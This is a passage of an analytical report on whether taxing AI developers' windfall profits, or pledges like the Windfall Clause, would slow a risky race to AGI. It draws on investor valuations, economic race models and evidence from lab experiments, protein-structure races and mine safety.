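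Investors are paying about 35 times a year's revenue for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares eventually traded at 20 times its annual profit, the company would need to make $75 billion a year after tax, more than its current revenue, to be worth $1.5 trillion. Almost all of the price therefore depends on future profits, and a tax on those profits would lower the price as soon as investors expected Congress to pass it.

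Investors don't have to expect total dominance from Anthropic. Alphabet made nearly $150 billion before tax in the United States in 2025. Anthropic could justify its price by earning roughly half that, about $75 billion, or by having a small chance of earning much more.

Investors became choosier in the autumn of 2026 but kept investing. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and eventually offered 980 million at $83, not counting the banks' extra shares. In the same weeks, OpenAI struggled to sell a much smaller stake, though its new price was still nearly 50% above its March valuation of $852 billion. One reason may be that its quarterly operating loss was about 24 times Anthropic's. If a tax reduced investors' expected returns, the developer with the weakest finances might lose its funding long before the others were much affected.

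A tax on AI profits would also hardly affect some investors' reasons to invest. The seven companies in Anthropic's private sale include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron, which earn money when Anthropic spends on chips or computing power, whether or not it ever makes large profits.

### How high a tax would stop the money

Suppose investors can put $100 billion into a developer that has a 10% chance of dominating the market. Their shares will be worth $3 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so on average they get back $300 billion.

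A 50% tax on the winnings would reduce the average return to $150 billion, which would still make the investment a good bet. At a rate of two thirds, investors would break even on average, and at any higher rate they would expect to lose money. The table gives this report's calculations, which ignore existing taxes.

| Tax on the winnings | Average return on $100 billion | Chance of success needed to break even |
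|---|---|---|
| None | $300 billion | 3.3% |
| 25% | $225 billion | 4.4% |
| 50% | $150 billion | 6.7% |
| Two thirds | $100 billion | 10% |
| 80% | $60 billion | 16.7% |

Funding might therefore barely change under a 60% tax but stop under a 70% tax. A government that raised the rate gradually could see no effect for years and wrongly conclude that the tax would never slow anyone down.

The limit depends on what investors demand and what they can deduct. Most want to do better than break even on such a risky bet. If they required an average return of $200 billion, they would stop investing once the tax passed one third. If the state let the winner deduct the original $100 billion, the break-even rate would rise only from 67% to 69%. If it also refunded the losers' losses at the tax rate, the bet would stay profitable on average at any rate below 100%.

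The drop would be less sudden if investors disagreed about the odds. Someone who thought the developer had a 5% chance of winning would leave once the tax passed 33%, while someone who thought it had a 20% chance would stay until the tax reached 83%. A developer could also respond to a moderate tax by buying fewer chips, as the rivals in the basic contest do. But a company may need to spend tens of billions of dollars to stay at the frontier at all, so it could cut spending only so far before it had to drop out.

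Because developers need repeated funding, investment is more likely to stop abruptly. Radar Digital cites a report that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, the $11 billion it has raised would last about three months. Anyone who invests now relies on other people to invest later. Investors who expect a tax to deter later investors have good reason to refuse now, even if they think the company has excellent prospects.

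Money that a developer has already spent has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer in the example has spent half of its $100 billion when Congress announces the tax. New investors need to put in only the other $50 billion for the same 10% chance, so the company can find funding at any tax rate up to 83%. At a rate of 75%, the earlier investors would lose half of their money on average, but the race would go on. A tax announced before investors commit their money can therefore stop more spending than the same tax announced halfway through.

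### Whether any developer can expect to dominate

The $3 trillion bet makes sense only if a winner can keep its lead long enough to profit from it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that anyone can. They mainly argue against the idea of a race with China, but much of their argument applies to companies too.

They point out that customers increasingly treat AI models as interchangeable and switch for a better price. AI models benefit little from the network effect that makes a social network more useful, and so harder to leave, as more people join. Developers also trade places on performance rankings from month to month.

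Developers can copy advances they couldn't have made themselves. OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, a design that Google's researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, yet the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model four months later. Developers also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Models that are free to download make copying easier still, and DeepSeek built some of its own models on Meta's Llama.

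Anthropic's revenue recently rose thirteenfold in a year, which would have been much harder if OpenAI's early lead had locked customers in. Anthropic's customers could leave just as quickly. But the growth shows that even a short lead can be worth tens of billions of dollars, so investors can find the race attractive without believing in permanent dominance.

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement: if a developer's AI could improve itself, a lead of a few months might keep growing. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would require exponential gains, while most technologies bring diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let others catch up. Investors who expect self-improvement to work dispute that returns will diminish, so the argument is unlikely to change their minds. They will fund the race as long as they believe the prize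 is large, even if they are wrong.

The effect of a tax on investors also depends on what they expect. The developer with a 10% chance of being worth $3 trillion is worth $300 billion on average, the same as one certain to be worth $300 billion in a competitive market, so a flat tax would affect both equally. By this report's calculation, an 80% windfall tax on value above $500 billion would reduce the first developer's average value to $100 billion, where investors only break even, and wouldn't affect the second. Such a tax would move money away from bets on dominance, the bets that reward finishing first.

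Copying can also reduce the reward for finishing first, even without a tax. Gan considers an extreme case in which every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds. In the model, developers therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set, at which the risk of catastrophe is 6%.

Real copying falls well short of this. By this report's calculation, a lead like OpenAI's four months over DeepSeek would still multiply a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.35 in Gan's model. The model also leaves out two things Gan notes: developers keep some research private, and publication helps foreign rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to release AI too early is more likely when competitors' technologies are more alike. Imperfect copying could therefore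 leave developers with similar models and a reason to hurry.

### What happens when a developer leaves

A tax that drives out one developer may not end the race, because each departure improves the odds for those that remain. Suppose three developers each make the $100 billion bet, and each has a 10% chance of coming to dominate. A 70% tax reduces each bet's average return to $90 billion, and one developer's investors withdraw. If the other two now have a 15% chance each, their bets return $135 billion on average and they continue. By this report's calculation, driving out a second developer would take a tax above 78%, and driving out the last, which would then have a 30% chance, would take one above 89%.

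In Gan's model, thinning the field slows the developers that remain by lowering their hurdle for accepting a month's delay.

| Racing developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With two developers instead of three, each has fewer rivals to take the prize from and takes account of half of the danger it adds, rather than a third.

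Going from four developers to three lowers the risk by six percentage points, while going from three to two lowers it by 22. The United States has four leading developers, so if these figures are roughly right, the first to drop out would reduce the risk much less than the second.

A tax combined with a developer's departure would lower the risk more than either alone. With three developers, taxing away two thirds of the prize lowered the risk to 49%. If the same tax also drove one of them out, the hurdle would fall to 3% a month by this report's calculation, and the risk would be between 33% and 49%, probably closer to 33%.

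These results rest on Gan's assumption that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many developers it has. When one leaves, the risk therefore falls only because the others slow down. Gan also considers the case in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, so a departure removes some. The two that remain then slow down much less, but by this report's calculation the risk still falls to between 51% and 60%. The benefit of going from three developers to two doesn't depend much on which assumption is right.

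This conclusion also holds under two different assumptions about who takes over the departing company's customers. The hurdle for two developers would be 5.5% if the departing company's ordinary business were added to the prize, and 4.25% if the remaining developers split that business equally regardless of who won. Both are well below 8.25%. But a departure would help less if a three-way race carried a lower risk than Gan's illustrative 75%.

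Having only two developers wouldn't guarantee restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-developer model, both may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the developers can. Choi and colleagues describe a case in which competition causes delay because each company waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. In that case, a company might have to experiment sooner if the rival it was waiting for went out of business.

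### When less money makes developers more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a crowded race is more dangerous, for a different reason. In their model, when the same resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, each one races even though it expects to lose by reaching AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies would continue "because other firms are racing." For example, suppose AGI would be worth $100 billion to the company that built it safely, a catastrophe would cost every company $100 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. A company that builds AGI then expects to lose $20 billion. If it lets a rival build equally dangerous AGI, it expects to lose $60 billion, because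 a catastrophe would still ruin it.

The critical number matters for a tax because it determines how extra money affects the danger. More money makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, but it can make AGI safer in a market with few companies, because they can afford to do more safety work alongside their other research.

A tax that cut developers' budgets would therefore make AGI less dangerous if there were many developers and more dangerous if there were few. In a crowded market, the tax might help at first by cutting budgets and driving some companies out, then do harm if only a few companies were left and it kept cutting their budgets. Lowering the rate after some companies had left might work better than keeping it constant.

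It is hard to know which market today's developers are in. Several of their leaders warn of catastrophe while investing heavily in AI, which is how companies above the critical number would behave. But leaders would also do this if they trusted their own company more than its rivals.

Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A windfall tax could fit that advice better than a tax on chips, because developers wouldn't pay it until they had made large profits. But it could still shrink their budgets before then if investors cut back.

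Gan's model gives less reason to worry about draining budgets or about what happens to a departing company's chips. If the two remaining developers took over the third's chips and each had 50% more computing power, then by this report's calculation they would cut the share they used for research from 11% to about 7% and finish at the same time as before. They could do this because developers in Gan's model can use spare chips to serve customers, whereas those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide everything between speed and safety. Real developers serve customers too, but they also complain of chip shortages, so they might well use extra chips for faster research.

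### Who would leave first

Having fewer developers in the race would help little if the most careful ones left. Suppose a careful developer's longer tests reduce its chance of winning the $3 trillion from 10% to 8%. Its investors would stop paying once the tax exceeded 58%, while investors in a less careful rival would keep paying until the tax reached 67%. A tax between those rates would drive out only the careful company.

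The remaining developers would have to be much more dangerous to cancel the benefit of having fewer of them. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two nearly halves the cumulative hazard. By this report's calculation, the remaining two would need to create about 80% more danger at any given pace than the original three did, assuming the added danger didn't make them slow down. That is possible if one company is far more careful than the rest, but less likely if all are similarly careless.

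As of late 2026, if a tax made investors more cautious, OpenAI would probably run into trouble before Anthropic, the more careful developer judging by its top rank in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Anthropic has just raised more than $117 billion and is close to covering its costs, while OpenAI depends much more on new investment.

However, xAI received an F in the same index and might outlast both, because it can draw on SpaceX's other businesses, as Google's and Meta's AI teams can draw on advertising profits. So a tax that investors disliked could leave the race to large companies that don't need outside investors, whatever their safety record. A government might also rescue a struggling developer that it considered important to national security.

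A developer that runs out of money may stay in the race if another company buys it. xAI kept developing models after SpaceX bought it. If a cloud company without a frontier AI team bought OpenAI, the number of competitors would stay the same, and OpenAI's researchers might have more computing power than before. The number would fall only if the buyer already had a frontier AI team and merged the two.

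Congress could try to influence which companies drop out by giving careful developers a lower rate. In the example above, a rate of 50% for the careful company and 70% for its rival would keep the careful one in business and drive the other out. This would work only if officials could tell which company was careful, and if investors trusted them to apply the same standards years later, when the profits arrived.

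## Do people cut fewer corners when the prize is smaller?

The models above assume that developers weigh the prize against the danger and take more care when the prize shrinks. Laboratory experiments and studies of other competitive fields give some evidence of whether people behave this way. However, the prize stayed the same throughout the experiment that most resembles an AI race.

### An AI race with a fixed prize

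Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

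Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither. In the main analysis, which covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

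Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than the 60% group, but the lower risk may not be the reason. In the 10% group, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

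These results are awkward for supporters of a tax, which would change the balance between prize and danger by reducing the prize. If people hardly responded when the danger rose by half, they might not respond much to a smaller prize either. The experiment can't settle this, because players may notice a change in the prize more than a change in a risk they have to calculate.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations of how people played. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. When a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round more than doubled, which is roughly like the chance rising from 45% to 65%. The link was weaker in another analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless throughout.

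The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

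### Why cutting the prize in this game would be a poor test

Simply repeating the experiment with a smaller prize would not be a fair test of the tax. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and the rival always chooses Safe. By this report's calculation, a player who also always chooses Safe earns 59 units, including half of the prize. A single Unsafe choice is enough to win outright and raises expected earnings to 103. If a tax took 90% of the prize, that choice would still raise expected earnings from 14 units to 19. The gain would be much smaller, but a player who cared only about money would still choose Unsafe.

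A smaller prize could even encourage more unsafe choices. If the maximum risk were 10%, the player in this example would earn most by choosing Unsafe in six of the nine rounds. With half the prize, the player would earn most by choosing Unsafe in all nine, because they would lose less in a setback but still earn 1.4 extra units from each Unsafe choice. Flat taxes had the same problem in Gan's model.

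### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game against copies of themselves, with the same prize and the same three levels of risk. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
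| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than most of the models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, they found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A rival's last move best predicted what people did next, but the level of risk best predicted what two of the Gemini models did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is closer to how the researchers had expected people to behave.

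Such models may not understand the game well. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Models were also very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model that it was running a company with a risk-seeking rather than a risk-averse executive raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If researchers cut the prize and a model became more careful, they would learn something about that model and its instructions, but little about how executives would respond to a tax.

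### When the winner takes everything

Other laboratory experiments have varied how the prize is divided. In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) let contestants pay to raise their average performance or to make it more variable. Greater variability is a gamble that helps contestants who need an exceptional result to win. As theory predicts, contestants spent substantial amounts on variability when the winner took the whole prize.

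How the prize is divided also affects how hard people try. They tend to try hardest when the best performer takes the whole prize, less hard when performance determines each contestant's chance of winning it, and least hard when each gets a share in proportion to performance. In theory, the last two arrangements should produce equal effort, so people seem to want something from winning besides the money.

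These findings favor a tax that narrows the gap between winner and runner-up. But someone who gambles in a laboratory contest endangers nobody else, and trying harder is not the same as being careless. The contests are better evidence that a smaller gap weakens competition than that it makes competitors safer.

### Scientists who race to publish

The best evidence from outside laboratory experiments comes from biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a public database that records when researchers collected their data, when they submitted their results, and how well their proposed structure fits the data. These records make it possible to measure how carefully researchers did the work separately from how important the work was.

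Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein was likely to attract, using facts that researchers could have known before they started. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on the promising proteins. Researchers finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

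Promising proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality of work on them. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many kinds of protein, and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as steeply as proteins became more promising, but it fell less. Using these groups as a comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months. The comparison isn't perfect, since the public groups chose different proteins and rarely wrote papers about them.

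A survey experiment supports the same explanation. The economists asked 309 of these biologists to imagine a project, and told them at random that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on it. Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower for care. Researchers in most of the other scientific fields surveyed gave similar answers. People may not do what they say in a survey, but these answers match the records of what biologists did.

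The study is relevant to a tax because it separates the size of the reward from the gap between first and second place. In Hill and Stein's model, doubling the value of a discovery makes people rush only by attracting more competitors. It has no direct effect on their pace because it raises the value of doing the work well by the same proportion. A larger gap between first and second place directly leads people to spend less time on the work. If AI developers behaved in the same way, a flat tax could slow them only by discouraging some from entering, while a tax that narrowed the gap could also lead those already racing to take more time.

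The economists suggest making the rewards for first and second place more equal, and some journals have promised to judge a paper the same way even if a rival has just published the same result. The study doesn't test whether such promises work. The scientists it covers also compete mainly for recognition, which governments don't tax. Later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost in rushed protein structures by redoing the work, which the economists estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, but nobody could repair an AI catastrophe that way.

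### Mines that earn more when prices rise

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose owners can't control the world price of the metal they mine. When prices rose, the mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*, a 1% rise in price increased serious injuries and deaths by 0.15% and violations by 0.13%.

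Serious injuries rise with metal prices because an hour spent on safety is an hour not spent digging, which costs a mine more when its metal is worth more. AI developers face a similar temptation to skimp on safety when testing delays a launch. The effect in mining is fairly small, however. By this report's calculation, halving the price of a metal would reduce serious injuries by about 10%, if the same relationship held for large price falls.

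A tax may affect safety less than a fall in prices does, because a lower price reduces a mine's revenue but not its costs, while a profit tax with full deductions reduces both. Owners may also hurry to dig while prices are high, but a permanent tax gives them no reason to wait for a better time. And mines don't race each other for a single prize, so the study can't show how safety responds to a smaller gap between winner and loser.

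Charles and colleagues also found that injuries fell when mines received more cash without a higher reward for extra production. This fits the warning from Frymire, and from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that developers with less money may spend less on safety.

Coal mines seem to respond more strongly when accidents become more costly. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied mines in states where another mine had suffered a disaster, which raised the expected cost of future accidents. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. The researchers estimated that the lost production was worth about two and a half times as much as the improvement in safety. That loss would not be worthwhile in an ordinary mine, but it could be if it prevented a much larger disaster.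 The results suggest that penalties for unsafe conduct may change behavior more than a smaller reward does.

### Would the fear of falling behind survive a smaller prize?

People may want to stay ahead even when little money depends on it. Some economists measure this desire by asking people to bid for a prize worth nothing, and some people do bid. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* found that people who said they cared more about winning also bid more for a cash prize. Participants who had earned their money before the contest overbid by 11% to 16% less than those who had been given it. If that carries over to companies, developers may be bolder with investors' money than with their own earnings.

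The protein races also show that a modest gap between first and second place can be enough to make people hurry. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that the runner-up is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and receives 21% fewer citations. Yet biologists who expected to face a rival planned to finish in about a third less time. They may overestimate the penalty for coming second, or care a lot about a small difference in reputation. Either way, a tax that halved the gap between first and second place in AI might leave developers plenty of reason to rush.

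On the other hand, researchers who cared less about being first did better work on promising proteins than those who cared more, while the two groups did about equally good work on unpromising proteins. This suggests that the fear of falling behind depends at least partly on what people expect to lose. A smaller prize might weaken that fear, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

Copying between rivals could strengthen the effect of a tax. If both players choose Unsafe 65% of the time after their rival has done so and 45% of the time otherwise, each ends up choosing it about 56% of the time, close to what the experiment found. If a tax made both players five percentage points less likely to choose Unsafe in either situation, the overall rate would fall by just over six points, by this report's calculation, because each would also respond to the other's greater care. If only one player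 became more careful, the rival's rate would fall by about one point. This favors a tax that reaches every developer, provided players in the experiment were actually responding to their rivals.

### How to test the claim directly

Researchers could run the same race with different taxes on the prize. For the tax to plausibly affect a player who cared only about money, they would have to stop paying extra for unsafe choices in each round and give both players an untaxed starting sum that they would lose in a setback. A setback caused by either player should also ruin both, as a catastrophe would.

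The experiment should compare taxes whose revenue disappears with taxes whose revenue the two players share equally, whoever wins. In the table, each player starts with 50 units, individual rounds pay nothing, and the maximum risk is 90%. The last column shows how much this report calculates a player would gain, on average, by choosing Unsafe once in a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe.

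| Tax on the prize | What happens to the revenue | Winner receives | Loser receives | Average gain from one Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No revenue | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| 50% | Lost | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| 50% | Shared | 75 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | Lost | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | Shared | 55 | 45 | −5.5 |

*The amounts received do not include the 50 units that each player has at the start.*

If people responded to money as the models assume, they would choose Unsafe less often as the tax rose, and least often when it was 90% and they shared the revenue. If they kept choosing Unsafe at 90%, some other motive would have to explain it. Two more groups would help identify that motive. One would race for no prize, to measure the desire to win for its own sake. The other would play without a rival, to show how often people choose Unsafe when nobody can overtake them.

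The test would be cheap. Given how much players varied in the original experiment, each group would need about 90 people to detect a fall of ten percentage points in Unsafe choices, or up to 180 if partners behaved very similarly. Detecting a five-point fall would take about four times as many. The original experiment paid each participant at most £7, so paying five groups of 180 at that rate would cost at most £6,300. It would be worth repeating the race with larger prizes and people who have managed competing companies, since executives stand to win billions and must answer to investors.

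## Does it matter who receives the tax revenue?

A tax on the winner slows the race more if the losers share the revenue, and not at all if the winner gets it back. The losers might also benefit if the money went to a cause they cared about.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is a pledge rather than a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The companies would sign early, while none of them knew who would win and the promise cost little. The table shows the paper's example, with dollar amounts that assume world output of about $120 trillion a year.

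| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit | Share of profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated what the pledge would cost a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. Because success is unlikely and far off, the pledge would cost only about $650 million in present value.

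Such a mild clause would hardly slow the current race. Even if Anthropic earned the $75 billion a year needed to justify its share price, it would owe nothing. The clause was meant mainly to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality.

The clause differs from a tax mainly in that companies can refuse to sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the companies most willing to sign may be those least likely to win, and they worry that investors would prefer companies that hadn't signed. But a contract could count the profits of a company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, which national tax systems struggle to do. It could also send money abroad, while a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax replace the clause.

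Companies have shown little interest in the clause. Jason, a product manager who recently proposed a revised version on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that it "has mostly sat on the shelf".

### Why the losers' opinion of the spending matters

Bova and colleagues added a stronger version of the clause to the Armstrong model, in which a leading company takes fewer precautions so that a rival won't overtake it. The winner gives away a share t of the prize, and w measures how much less the companies value a donated dollar than a dollar of their own profit. If w is 0, they value the two equally. If w is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to them, and if w is 1, it is worth nothing.

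Enmity is the share of the winner's payoff that a company misses if a rival wins instead. The clause multiplies it by

(1 − t)/(1 − tw)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. Without the clause, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0.2, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. Now suppose the winner gives away half of the prize, and the companies value the donations fully. Winning is still worth 1, but losing is now worth 0.6: 0.1 from the half the winner keeps and 0.5 from the half it gives away. Enmity falls to 0.4, so the leader can double its safety level to 0.5.

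| Pledge | Value of winning | Value of losing | Effective enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Half the prize, w = 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Half the prize, w = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Half the prize, w = 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

In this model, a tax slows the race only if the losing companies value what the government does with the money. If they don't, the tax shrinks the value of winning and losing by the same proportion, as a flat tax does.

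A windfall tax that leaves the runner-up untaxed can help even if nobody values the revenue, but how the money is used still matters a lot. In the earlier example, the winner earns $100 billion, the runner-up earns $30 billion, and a 50% tax on profits above $40 billion raises $30 billion. The table gives this report's calculations for a lead of 0.2.

| Use of the $30 billion | Value of winning | Value of losing | Risk of disaster |
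|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 billion | $30 billion | 71% |
| Spending that neither company values | $70 billion | $30 billion | 65% |
| Equal payments to both companies | $85 billion | $45 billion | 58% |
| Spending that both value as much as profit | $100 billion | $60 billion | 50% |
| Payment to the runner-up alone | $70 billion | $60 billion | 0% |

Spending the revenue on something both companies value slows racing more than dividing the cash between them, because each company counts the full $30 billion as a benefit. Paying the revenue to the runner-up works best in the model because it leaves so little to gain by overtaking. In practice, it could attract companies that enter the race only to collect the payment.

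Gan's model gives a similar ranking. A tax of two thirds of the prize lowered the threshold for accepting a month's delay to 4.5%, or to 3.25% if the developers shared the revenue equally. By this report's calculation, the threshold would fall to 2.25% if all three developers valued the spending as much as their own profit.

Few developers would value ordinary government spending that highly. A company that cares only about profit gains nothing when the state builds houses with a rival's taxes. Leaders who want AI to benefit everyone might value it more, so the tax's effect on racing depends on motives that are hard to observe.

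The runner-up's opinion of who receives the revenue matters most, because the leader would be more careful if the runner-up were less tempted to overtake it. If the runner-up is Chinese, an American tax that pays for American health care gives it no reason to hold back. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that sharing the money internationally could weaken competition between countries.

### Whether companies would agree to share

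Bova and colleagues find that companies often have good reason to sign even a very demanding clause. The earlier race between three teams ended safely only 12.5% of the time on average, and a team that doesn't yet know its position in that race can expect a payoff of about 6% of the prize.

If the winner had to give away everything, nobody would gain by overtaking, and the race would be completely safe. By this report's calculation from their formula, the teams would prefer this arrangement as long as they valued each donated dollar at more than about six cents. Bova and colleagues find more generally that companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

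In the model, a company that signs and later discovers it is ahead would often want a weaker clause, but would usually still prefer the original to none. With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and w at 0.2, the leader does best by pledging 79% of the prize, the smallest share that allows complete safety. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.84, because a smaller prize that it is sure to enjoy is worth more than a large one that it will probably lose in a disaster.

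Bova and colleagues would have the clause take effect only if every competitor joined, to protect companies that sign. A single company could therefore block it. Congress could tax American developers without their consent, but it would still need other countries to cooperate.

These results also assume that a company can't make windfall profits without risking disaster, and that leaders respond to average payoffs. A leader who thinks their own AI is safe would see much less reason to give up most of the prize.

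### When the winner controls the money

Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers place the same value on donations. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that this would not be true if the winning company's chief executive could choose which causes to fund.

Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that earns $100 billion. Without the clause, the founder's share of the profit is $10 billion. If the clause makes the company give away half of its profit and the founder directs the donations, the founder has $5 billion to keep and $50 billion to give away. The founder couldn't spend the $50 billion on personal luxuries, but could use much of it to promote political and social causes. For a very rich person with strong opinions, that may be almost as good as owning the money.

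The losers would also be worse off. Their executives and investors often own shares in rivals through retirement savings and index funds, and the clause would take part of the profits from those shares. They might also dislike the winner's causes.

We can add to the model the assumption that whoever wins values the donations fully and the losers don't value them at all. By this report's calculation, a pledge to donate half the prize would then raise enmity from 0.8 to 0.9, and the leader's safety level would fall from 0.25 to 0.22. The pledge would therefore make the race slightly more dangerous.

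Putting the company's board in charge probably wouldn't solve the problem. The post predicts that a board would stop obvious abuses but otherwise leave the choice to management, especially where founders hold shares with extra votes.

An independent trust would be a better recipient, and O'Keefe and colleagues have already sketched several. In one, experts from different countries would fund projects to improve people's lives. Several experts would have to approve each grant, and an outside party could sue if the experts misused the money. In another, every living person would be an equal beneficiary.

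In a 2023 comment, the post's author wrote that no company was known to have set up such a trust, and that management would have a lot of influence over its design. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some say over the spending to encourage them to sign, but this could bring back part of the problem the trust is meant to solve.

The post recommends that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, and lists several options, such as equal cash payments to everyone or payments to the US government. If the money would go to the same people whoever won, executives would not need to win in order to control where it went. A tax achieves this automatically unless the winner can influence how the government spends the revenue, so it is safer than a pledge that lets management choose the beneficiaries.

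### Public funds and shared ownership

Public dividends would also go to the same people whichever developer won, but they would be too small to change most developers' incentives. Senator Sanders's fund would pay each American about $1,000 in its first year. That could matter a great deal to a poor family, but it would not console an executive who had lost a race worth billions. The payments would make losing less painful mainly for leaders who cared about the families receiving them.

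The fund's votes might matter more than its dividends. According to Tom's Hardware, a seven-member commission would control half the voting shares in American AI companies and could "block decisions that hurt the American people". An owner with equal stakes in rival companies gains nothing when one of them beats another. The commission would therefore have a financial reason, which the separate companies lack, to support a joint slowdown. But it might also want high dividends, and the president would nominate its members, so it wouldn't necessarily vote for caution.

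Rival companies could also own parts of one another. Suppose the investors in each of Gan's three developers held 80% of their own company and 10% of each rival. By this report's calculation, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay would fall from 8.25% to about 6%. If they held 60% of their own company and 20% of each rival, it would fall below 4%, and the risk of catastrophe would be between 33% and 49% instead of 75%.

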